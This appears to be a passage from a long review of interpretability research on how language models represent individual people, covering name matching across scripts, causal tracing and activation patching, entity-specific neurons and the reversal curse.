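The model answers yes when the margin is above zero. Suppose three true pairs have margins of −1, −2 and −3, and three false pairs have margins of −5, −6 and −7. Every true pair has a higher margin than every false pair, but the model answers no to all six. Adding 4 to each margin makes all six answers correct without adding any information about the people.

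Something similar happens in Qwen2.5-7B. For Marathi questions about the 120 test people in Devanagari, the model accepted only 6.5 percent of the true pairs. Yet its AUROC was 0.952, meaning that a randomly chosen true pair had a 95.2 percent chance of getting a higher margin than a randomly chosen false pair. Adding one constant, chosen on separate data, to every margin raised balanced accuracy from 0.525 to 0.879. The best probe reached 0.933, so the constant closed 87 percent of the gap between the model's original accuracy and the probe's.

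So most of the failure comes from the model's threshold for answering yes. The script still affects the ranking, since AUROC over all 601 pairs was 0.037 higher in Latin script for Marathi questions. Because the true pairs tend to look alike, a good ranking could also depend largely on spelling. The constant shows that the model's output contains useful information about which names match, but the source of that information is uncertain.

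### Changing the answer from inside

Gopal and colleagues also used activation patching to find where the script makes a difference. They took pairs that Qwen2.5-7B rejected in Devanagari but accepted when at least one name was in Latin script, and copied states from the successful run into the failing one. Patching the second name in the question raised the margin by about 3 points on average, while patching the first had almost no effect. This makes sense because the model can't compare the names until it reaches the second. The pattern held when they swapped the names.

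As a control, the team tested whether the patch had to come from the right person. With Marathi questions, a state from the right pair raised the margin by 2.09 points more than one from a different pair. With Hindi and English questions, the team found no reliable difference. The effect was also greater at the second name when the names were invented. Much of what the patch transfers may therefore be a general signal that two names match, with only part of it specific to the people.

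Changing the model's actual answers took a larger intervention. When the team patched both names and the question mark across layers 12 to 17, between 50 and 71 percent of the wrong answers became correct, and the model still rejected every matched false pair. These figures come from only 12 to 24 pairs in each language. Patching only the probe's direction at one layer transferred almost none of the effect, whereas patching another single direction transferred about half. The toy model of reporters and defendants also had an accurate probe whose direction had little influence on the output.

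The team then tried adding a fixed vector for each layer at the second name, using the same vectors whichever people the question named. Acceptance of true Marathi pairs rose from 6.5 to 33.5 percent, with 98.5 percent of false pairs still rejected. But adding a constant to the final margin instead gave 31.2 percent at nearly the same error rate, so the vectors seem mainly to make the model more likely to answer yes. An earlier, single-layer version of the correction had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

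### Different people with identical names

Two different people appear under the name Oghul Qaimish in records of the Mongol world. If a model is given only that name twice and asked whether the two records refer to the same person, the text of the question is the same whether the correct answer is yes or no, so no rule that uses only the text can be right in both cases. Better spelling rules or more knowledge of history can't help, because the question doesn't indicate which Oghul Qaimish each record refers to. The model can guess that they are the same person, on the assumption that identical names usually belong to one person, or it can decline to answer.

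In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked five models whether two records referred to the same person, using historical people whose names appear in several languages and scripts. The models first saw only the names, then also saw a short description drawn from the source of each record. The descriptions included details such as dates, relatives and offices, but no statement that two names were equivalent. Five of the questions involved different people with identical names. The models got none of these 25 answers right from the names alone. With the descriptions, they got 24 right and declined to answer once.

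Chen and Zhang counted a refusal to decide as a failure, so the zero does not mean that the models merged the two people 25 times. Across all 108 questions for which descriptions were available, the four commercial models declined to decide 65 to 95 percent of the time when they saw only names. Declining is often the right response, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never did so.

Given both names and descriptions, the commercial models answered 99 or 100 percent of the 108 questions correctly, and Qwen3-8B answered 88 percent. With the descriptions alone, scores ranged from 81 to 94 percent. A system that only measured how similar two descriptions were in meaning reached 86 percent. A model could therefore answer many of the questions by judging whether two passages describe the same kind of life, without any stored representation of either person.

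Names can also make a model's judgments worse. Qwen3-8B correctly judged ten pairs to be different people from their descriptions alone, but judged each pair to be the same person once it also saw their names. All 13 errors it made with both names and descriptions were false mergers, including three it had already made from the descriptions alone. Its overall accuracy fell from 94 to 88 percent when the names were added. That drop could be due to chance, but since all the errors were false mergers, they suggest that similar names pushed the model towards a match.

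*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gave models documents about several people called Michael Jordan and asked where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often combined facts about different men or answered without specifying which man they meant. Models have since become better at distinguishing people who share a name.

### Ordinary people with famous or common names

Most people with a namesake aren't in Wikidata or a medieval chronicle. Wang and Song (2026) studied a situation closer to theirs in *When the Text Is Silent*. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people the names of 995 public figures, and told three recent commercial models to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text.

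When the text contradicted the celebrity's life, such as by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models filled in the celebrity's details. This is good evidence that a strong association with a name need not override a text's description of the person. But when the text didn't mention the person's work, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percent of the time, age group 14.9 percent of the time, and country 6.8 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. Names that shared only a first name or surname with the celebrity had no such effect, so Luna was responding to the full name.

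One text read, "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden," and Luna labelled her an entertainer. A human reader might also assume that this is the singer, which nothing in the sentence rules out. Luna broke the instruction to use only the text, but it did not necessarily confuse two people it had represented separately. When Wang and Song added a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure and was not that figure, Luna stopped using the celebrity's occupation, age and country altogether.

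Researchers often don't know themselves whether a common name refers to one living person or several. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation researchers, includes a small test in which two Claude models judged 372 pairs of author names that shared a surname and first initial. The models were also given paper titles, journals and shared co-authors, and could answer "same person", "different people" or "unsure". They gave the same answer for 157 pairs, and for 96 of those the answer was "unsure".

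Both models classified seven pairs as the same person with high confidence. One pair was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, whose Korean given names are clearly different. Both models treated the two researchers' shared co-authors as proof that they were the same person.

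## Where a model looks up facts about a person

When a model completes "Joe Montana plays the sport of", it reads the name at the start of the prompt but has to predict the answer at "of". Experiments on many models suggest that they do this in similar steps. Early layers combine the tokens of the name into a unit. Early and middle layers then add facts associated with that unit to the vector at the name's final token, called the last subject token. In later layers, attention carries the relevant fact, here the sport, to the position where the model predicts the answer.

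If a model stores a single record for each known person, the natural place to look for it is the vector at the last token of the person's name.

### Joining the pieces of a name

Researchers call the first step detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that some of it is visible in a model's weights without running the model. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* found that, as a side effect, the vector at the end of a name such as "Eiffel Tower" or a word split into several tokens, such as "northeastern", quickly loses information about the individual tokens in the early layers.

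If a model combines the tokens of a name into a single vector, it should be able to write out the whole name from that vector. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this on names of people, places and organisations. They took the vector at a name's last token and fed it back into the model as if it were an ordinary input token, along with a learned vector that prompted the model to write out a name. With no other text as input, the best models reproduced up to 65 percent of the names exactly. When the researchers did the same with random sequences of three tokens, the median length of the names, the best model reproduced only 9 percent, so models process names differently from arbitrary strings.

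A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its number of tokens, so a model would probably fail on "Orla Venn" because the name is rare, not because it has four tokens. Phi-2's success rate rose from 64 to 93 percent when it could also copy the name from the surrounding text. The last token of a rare name therefore often doesn't hold the whole name, but the model can use attention to retrieve the rest from earlier tokens.

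The best vector for writing out a name is different from the best one for finding facts about the person or thing it names. Morand and colleagues found that averaging the vectors of all of a name's tokens made it easier to write out the name from the result, but harder to identify which country a landmark is in.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that facts gather at the last token of the subject. It introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

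1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researchers put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish.

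If P is the probability of the correct answer, two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(corrupted, with that state restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much of that drop restoring one state recovers. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 facts it could complete correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 18.5 percentage points. For each prompt, they then restored the state of the last subject token at the layer where this helped most, which raised the average probability to 19.5 percent. The indirect effect was therefore 11.0 points, so restoring a single vector recovered about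 60 percent of the lost probability.

The best layer varies from prompt to prompt, so the average effect at any fixed layer is lower. The highest was 8.7 points, at layer 15. The team also restored the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks separately. Restoring one MLP output had almost no effect, which suggests the model builds up the useful information over many layers rather than in one step. The team therefore restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, this had an average effect of up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs but only 1.6 for attention outputs.

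The team also restored states while holding the later MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. Restoring states from the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring states from higher layers still did. The early states evidently depend on the MLP blocks above them for their effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recognise the subject and recall its properties, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Whether this shows engineers which weights to edit is a separate question, covered later under model editing.

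### Adding facts and picking one out

Causal tracing locates a useful state but doesn't show what it contains. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined the contents by converting the vector at the last subject token into scores for words, which the model normally does only after its last layer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the top words for Joe Montana included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired", although completing the prompt required only one fact.

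To measure this on a larger scale, the team took the 50 highest-scoring words for each subject and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP blocks at that token in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88 percent, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent. This fits the idea that early MLP blocks supply most of the facts, though turning a middle-layer vector into words only approximates its contents.

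The same researchers blocked attention to trace how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. When the final position could not attend to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention in earlier layers to the rest of the prompt, which contains the question, reduced that probability by 35 to 45 percent. Information about the question therefore seems to reach the final position before the fact does.

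In 68 percent of GPT-2's correct answers, the answer itself was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the final position. At the name's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting one fact from many and not just passing on the most prominent one.

Researchers have studied the lookup step in more detail in Pythia 2.8B, an open model, using the names of 1,500 athletes. An athlete's name gives few clues to whether they play baseball, basketball or American football, so the model has to memorise most of the answers. Attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers then turn the combination into a vector from which a linear readout can recover the sport. A version of the model with little more than these parts was still right 86 percent of the time.

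No single neuron or layer did the lookup, and the readout improved gradually from layer to layer. The researchers could not explain the process neuron by neuron, and suspect that it is a large lookup table with no simpler structure. Text before the name had little influence on these early layers. If that holds generally, the model would begin with the same lookup for two athletes called Michael Jordan and would have to separate them later.

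### Several facts in one vector

On the single-record view, different questions about a person should draw on the same state. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested something close to this. They asked whether a simple formula could take the state at a person's name and produce the state from which the model predicts its answer:

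o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the state at the last subject token in some middle layer, and o is the final state from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and the vector b belong to one relation, such as "plays the instrument". The researchers estimated them from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affected o. These estimates understated how much o changes with s, so the number β scales up that effect. The same W and b must also work for people outside the eight examples.

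The researchers tested the formula on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48 percent of them, it gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. They also used the formula for instruments in reverse, to calculate how to change the state for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", as it does for Cat Stevens, instead of "trumpet". Such edits usually worked for the relations that the formula predicted well, with a correlation of 0.84. So for these relations, the model seems to use the information that the formula extracts from the state.

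One example is Bill Bradley, a basketball player who became a US senator. While GPT-J processed "Bill Bradley was a", the formula for sports gave basketball and the formula for universities gave Princeton, both from the same set of internal states. The model didn't need either fact to predict the next word. We'd expect this if the model attached several facts to one representation of Bradley.

The linear formula does poorly on many other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method recovered more than 6 percent of its answers. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in OLMo 3 7B. The formula matched the model's answer 87.5 percent of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5 percent for a person's father.

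The researchers think the linear formula works for facts that a name brings up even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. They built a readout from the prompt "[name] is known for", without using any information about the relations they later tested. The more highly this readout ranked the model's eventual answers for a relation, the better the formula worked for that relation, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the city's country 96 percent of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father's name 11 percent of the time.

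If this is right, the state at a name is more like a summary of what the person is famous for than a complete record. The other facts may be there in a form that a linear formula can't extract, or the model may retrieve them only after it has processed the question. The successes also need careful interpretation, because these tests check only the first token of an answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about which university they attended began with "University", which doesn't show that the model could identify the specific university.

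### What newer experiments have changed

Most of this early work used GPT-2 and GPT-J and tested facts with one fixed answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied facts that change over time, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but if the year is 2020, it is Juventus.

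Researchers copied the model's internal state at the last name token from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another. This raised the score for the first year's answer, lowered the score for the second year's, and hardly changed the scores for answers from other years. A general "2010" signal, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. So the state at the name is specific to both the subject and the year, and text before a name can change what the model looks up there, at least by the middle layers.

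They also found a second route, in which the final position reads the year directly from the middle layers onwards and upper MLP blocks turn it into a preference for one answer. The model used both routes for most queries. The three-step account still describes much of what happens, but part of the choice takes place outside the state at the name. A single-record view is compatible with this if the record holds several dated clubs and other parts of the model help choose between them.

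Models also differ in how much they rely on MLP and attention blocks to recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, the effect on recall peaked in early MLP blocks, as in earlier studies. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention at the last subject token had a larger effect. However, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found that Qwen2.5-7B also depends on specific MLP neurons to recall facts about particular entities.

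Their tests did not all agree. Restoring early attention outputs in the Qwen models helped a lot, but holding those outputs at their corrupted values did little harm. When the researchers removed the outputs completely, attention again appeared more important. Choe and colleagues argue that the second test was too weak to suppress attention. Alternatively, other parts of these models may be able to supply the same information. Either way, all of the models they tested rely on the last subject token, but the type of block that processes the information there varies between models.

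### What a trace can miss

Suppose a causal trace of "Orla Venn works as a" shows that restoring the state at "enn" brings back "reporter". The answer depends on that state, which partly meets the use test. But the state might represent the person, the name "Orla Venn" or a type of person, or it might hold just a single link from the name to the word "reporter". Each would produce the same trace, because the noise destroys everything the model gets from the name, and the restored state may bring back any part of it.

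Some of the traced facts may not require knowledge of the subject. For example, a model can often guess that someone with a French-sounding name speaks French. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, from the dataset that Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues both used. It classed 510 of them as probably answered by such shortcuts and 478 as probably recalled exactly, though either group may include lucky guesses. An average over all the prompts therefore combines recall of facts about individuals with guesses based on cues such as names.

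When Meng and colleagues traced how a model recalled where Madame de Montesson died, the internal state that mattered most was at "Madame", not at the end of her name. The title suggests a Frenchwoman, which may have been enough to guess a place. In Geva and colleagues' data, GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". That looks like a representation partly of Sukarno himself and partly of a generic Southeast Asian leader.

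Some facts may not be stored with the person's state. Geva and colleagues examined the weights of attention heads in cases where attention picked out the answer. In about 30 percent of these cases in GPT-2, and 39 percent in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked one of the name's tokens directly to the answer. The method is only approximate because it looks at tokens in isolation, but the association view predicts such links.

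Researchers have also criticized the noise itself. Meng and colleagues found that it had to be strong, because weaker noise did too little damage to measure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than theirs, and that researchers now seldom use the method. Strong noise creates a different problem because it gives the model vectors unlike any that occurred in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied attention heads that copy the correct name from a sentence containing two. After noise, these heads split their attention almost evenly between the names, and patching failed to restore their normal behaviour. Patching nearly restored that behaviour when the researchers replaced a name with another real name instead of adding noise.

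Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise and found the same peak at the last subject token. Geva and colleagues blocked attention instead of adding noise, and their results also point to the name, so we can be fairly confident of the location. But swapping names is also better suited to our question than adding noise. If researchers replace Venn with another court reporter, the two prompts share a profession, so restoring Venn's state can change the answer only through something that differs between the two women or their names.

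Even when a causal trace reliably points to the end of a name, the model's state there may be mostly about someone else. Rohweder and colleagues examined what OLMo 3 7B associates with the actor Barry Sobel. The top five words in their readout included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel much better. For another actor, Rolf Thommessen, the top result was the start of "whistleblower" or a similar word, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing service. In both cases the surname seems to have outweighed the first name. A causal trace could still point to the last token of "Barry Sobel", because the model's answer would depend on the state there even if that state were mostly about the rabbi.

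## Neurons and features that respond to one person

Thousands of neurons contribute to the vector at the end of a name, which is one reason the vector for "Barry Sobel" can be mostly about a different Sobel. In a simpler arrangement, each well-known person would have their own unit, active when, and only when, the text is about that person. Such units would be direct evidence for the single-record view. Engineers would also know where to look when a model makes a false claim about somebody.

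### Concept cells, person neurons and person features

Neuroscientists use the half-serious term "grandmother cell" for a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported similar cells in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One cell responded to several photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to about 80 other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells. But nobody can show a patient enough pictures to prove that a cell responds to only one person, and Quian Quiroga's group later described the coding as sparse but not "grandmother-cell" coding.

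In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of Donald Trump, and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for famous people, including Rosalind Franklin. However, a larger autoencoder can have features for more people, so if Orla Venn had no feature, the autoencoder might just be too small. A neuron is a better test case because it is part of the model itself.

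### Searching for an entity cell

Yona and colleagues searched seven language models for MLP neurons devoted to a single person, place or other thing, which they call entity cells. They chose 200 well-known entities and gave the models short phrases about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron. Some neurons are always more active than others, so the team rescaled each activation:

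z = (activation − the neuron's average on generic text) / its standard deviation on generic text

They then ranked the neurons by a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / standard deviation of z

The best candidate is a neuron that responds strongly to the name and by about the same amount in every phrase. Here are three invented neurons, with their z values for the origin, role and location of Donald Trump:

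| Neuron | z values | Mean | Standard deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 0.82 | 99 |
| B | 2, 9, 16 | 9 | 5.72 | 14 |
| C | 1.9, 2, 2.1 | 2 | 0.08 | 49 |

Neuron A scores highest, as it should. Neuron C responds weakly but so steadily that it scores well above B, and if its values varied half as much, it would nearly match A. The team reports using only two prompts per entity, so a weak neuron could score well just because its two values happened to be close. The score also doesn't compare one entity with another. A neuron that responded to every president could rank first for all of them, so a high score only makes a neuron a candidate for responding to one person.

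In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, the top-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 198 of the 200 entities. This fits the earlier evidence that these layers assemble names from their pieces. But the score may favour early layers, because the phrases differ only in the words before the name, which have had little chance to influence the activity at the name so early in the model.

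A network with random weights would probably also contain neurons in its early layers that respond consistently to "Donald Trump", because the same tokens always enter the network as the same vectors. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several standard methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The case for entity cells therefore depends on what happens when researchers change the cells' activity, and on how good the controls are.

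### Suppressing and activating a cell

The top neuron for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B is number 10941 in layer 2. Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 1 down to −3 and measured how well the model recalled facts about Obama. They scored recall relative to the model's answers about unfamiliar names, with 1 as the normal level. At −3, recall fell to 0.123 for Obama and stayed at 0.996 for Trump. The team ran the same kind of test for all 200 entities and found 131 neurons whose suppression substantially reduced recall of the entity without disrupting the model in general.

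Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 changes its output more than switching it off does. If the neuron normally adds 10 units of its fixed vector to the residual stream, switching it off is a change of 10 units, while multiplying by −3 makes it add −30, a change of 40. The result is good evidence that the vector is specifically related to Obama, since Trump was also a president and his score barely moved. It is weaker evidence that the model can't recall facts about Obama without this neuron. Michelle Obama would have been a stricter control than Trump, because she shares Barack Obama's surname and many of his associations.

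The team also tried the reverse, activating a cell when the name was absent:

1. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. At X, they inserted an average vector for entities in general, so that the model would treat X as some person or thing.
3. They then set one neuron to the activation it has for the missing entity, or to an exaggerated version of it.
4. They checked whether the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

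With the real name in place, the model passed this check on 109 of 262 questions, which the team then used for the comparison. The entity's own neuron brought back a correct answer on 63.3 percent of these questions. The average vector alone and a neuron belonging to another entity each did so on 1.8 percent. Using several neurons instead of one made little difference, since 41 of 79 entities passed with one neuron and 42 with several.

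The 63.3 percent is probably too high, because the team tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from average, and kept the best. If an irrelevant injection worked 1.8 percent of the time and the nine attempts were independent, at least one would work roughly 15 percent of the time. The tuning alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though a fixed strength would give a fairer estimate. Yona and colleagues also point out that scoring only the first token can reward word association. For example, the test would count a vector that made "Michelle" more likely in any sentence as encoding whom Obama married.

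### Which people have one

The paper's list of cells is less clear-cut than its main result, especially for people. Of the 48 entries under people, 26 (54 percent) have a neuron that passed the suppression test, compared with 68 percent for places. Five of the 26 are bare first names (David, Francis, Jacob, Paul and Peter), and Krishna, Rama and Thor are gods. The phrase "The role of Paul" doesn't indicate which Paul is meant, so a neuron that responds steadily to such phrases may detect the name rather than a particular person, as the "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B does.

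The remaining 18 include Abraham Lincoln, Queen Victoria and Edgar Allan Poe. The neurons for George Washington, Elizabeth II and Mark Twain were among those that failed, so this method doesn't find a neuron for every famous person.

Helen of Troy shares a top neuron with the city of Troy, and the football club Atlético de Madrid shares one with Madrid. The team measured activity at the last token of each name, and the names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons seem to respond to "Troy" and "Madrid" wherever they occur. Both Madrid entries passed the suppression test, so passing it doesn't show that a neuron is exclusive to one entity. The last word doesn't always determine the top neuron, though, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

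The evidence on alternative names is better, though narrow. Most misspellings and other variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. The short and full names of the FBI likewise led to one neuron, and the name of Paris in several scripts led to another. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron.

These checks are relevant to the sameness test, but they cover only Obama, and most variants of his name look alike. The distinctness test would need two people who share a name. For example, the cell for "Will Smith" passed the suppression test, but we don't know whether it responds to text about the English comedian Will Smith as well as text about the American actor.

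The method worked much less well in other model families:

| Model | Neurons that passed suppression (of 200) | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, other forms of a name led to the same neuron only 30 to 50 percent of the time. OLMo did well on the injection test, but suppressing its neurons also impaired recall of the control entity. Even the newer Qwen3-8B gave noisier results for Obama and Trump, so the paper uses London and Paris as examples for that model. These models may spread a person over several neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss. Either way, a dedicated neuron can't be the usual way that language models represent a famous person.

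### The 2026 debate about neurons

Until recently, most interpretability researchers would have been surprised to find even one neuron that responds only to Barack Obama. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Its best-known example was a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

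Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers, himself included, misread such examples. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, he estimates that about 90 percent of sides have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. One neuron mainly responds to Trump. It also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, much like the CLIP neuron.

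The Trump neuron also responds faintly to his associates, so whether it counts as a neuron for one person depends on how weak an activation we include. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the part of a Qwen model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent, which is a reason to concentrate on strong activations. If the Trump neuron works the same way, its faint responses may make little difference to what the model writes. But the team also found neurons with several distinct roles, including one mainly for Colorado and occasionally for tornadoes.

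Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This makes it more believable that a neuron could add a vector specific to Obama. It isn't evidence that models distinguish people who share a name, because the "John" neuron also adds only one concept at a time, the name.

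Other researchers think Cammarata claims too much. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

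Even if each neuron is readable, there could be too many to give a simple account of how a model represents a person. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 active neurons per token, so a neuron for Obama would be a tiny part of that activity. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B gets from a city to the capital of its state, and found that small sets of neurons, rather than single ones, handled steps such as identifying the state. Steering those sets changed the model's answer. Models may well use small sets of neurons to represent people too.

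Most people must also share neurons, at least in a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B, because there are too many people for each to have one. The model has roughly 530,000 MLP neurons, and only about 114,000 of them are in the first six layers, where nearly all the top cells were. English Wikipedia alone has more than a million biographies, and the same neurons also have to handle everything else, such as places, films and grammar.

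Cammarata trained image models that differed in size by a factor of 300. In the small models, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger models had separate neurons for specific cars. By analogy, a language model might have a neuron for Trump but represent Venn with shared neurons for journalists, courts and English surnames. That combination could also fit another court reporter.

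A model may be able to represent more individuals in its residual stream than in its MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the stream as almost perpendicular directions, but not into the MLP neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would create too much interference. If that's right, a person could have their own direction in the stream without their own neuron, and researchers who searched only the neurons would miss them.

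### Access to facts and the facts themselves

Even a neuron that responded only to Obama might contain none of the facts about him. Suppose it adds a fixed vector u at the end of his name. In a later layer, one neuron detects u and adds a vector for "Michelle", and another detects u and adds one for "Hawaii". If researchers suppress the Obama neuron, the model can no longer produce either fact. But the two later neurons are unchanged, and supplying u in some other way would restore both facts.

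The results for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this. The model's entity cells are mostly in the first few layers, while Geva and colleagues found that facts accumulate over many layers of MLP blocks. Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as points of access to facts that are spread across the model. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron could therefore give access to dozens of facts, each of which depends on many other neurons.

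A dedicated access point would also help the model distinguish people whose names overlap. A neuron for basketball players might add one number for the first name and another for the surname, and become active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also be active for Tim Jordan or Michael Duncan, even if neither man plays basketball, because swapping the surnames doesn't change the sum of the two totals. If an earlier neuron detects the full name "Michael Jordan" and adds its own vector, later neurons can respond to that vector instead. Training could therefore favor units that detect full names.

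Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of them appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. Suppressing an entity cell could likewise block access to a false claim about a person without removing it. One way to check would be to suppress the Barack Obama cell and ask who Michelle Obama's husband is. A correct answer would show that the model still holds the marriage in some form, but the model could have either reached the same fact from her name or used a separate link stored under it.

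## One record per person or many separate associations

If a model keeps a single record for each person, it should be able to recall a fact about someone however a question identifies them, whereas a model that stores separate associations has to learn each connection separately.

### The reversal curse

Models often learn a fact in one direction only. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented celebrities, whom no model could have encountered in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on a small set of new text that included the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'."

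The name always came before the description for 30 facts and after it for another 30. A final 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts work both ways. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers then asked the model, in new wordings, about the facts that had appeared in only one order.

| Order in training | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
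|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Each description was meant to fit only one person. Otherwise the test would be unfair, since knowing that "Venn is a reporter" isn't enough to tell which reporter a question is about. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the same point about swapping the two halves of a sentence.

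The model might have learned slightly more than its answers showed, so the team also checked the probabilities it assigned to names. Given Barrington's description, GPT-3 assigned her name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models and more data didn't help.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 percent of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when asked about her. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning test, because the researchers couldn't check in which order or orders GPT-4's training text named each parent and child.

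These results are evidence against a single record. If GPT-3 kept one record per person, the sentence about Barrington should have added an entry to hers, and a description that fits only her should lead back to that record. GPT-3 seems instead to have learned a link from a name to a phrase.

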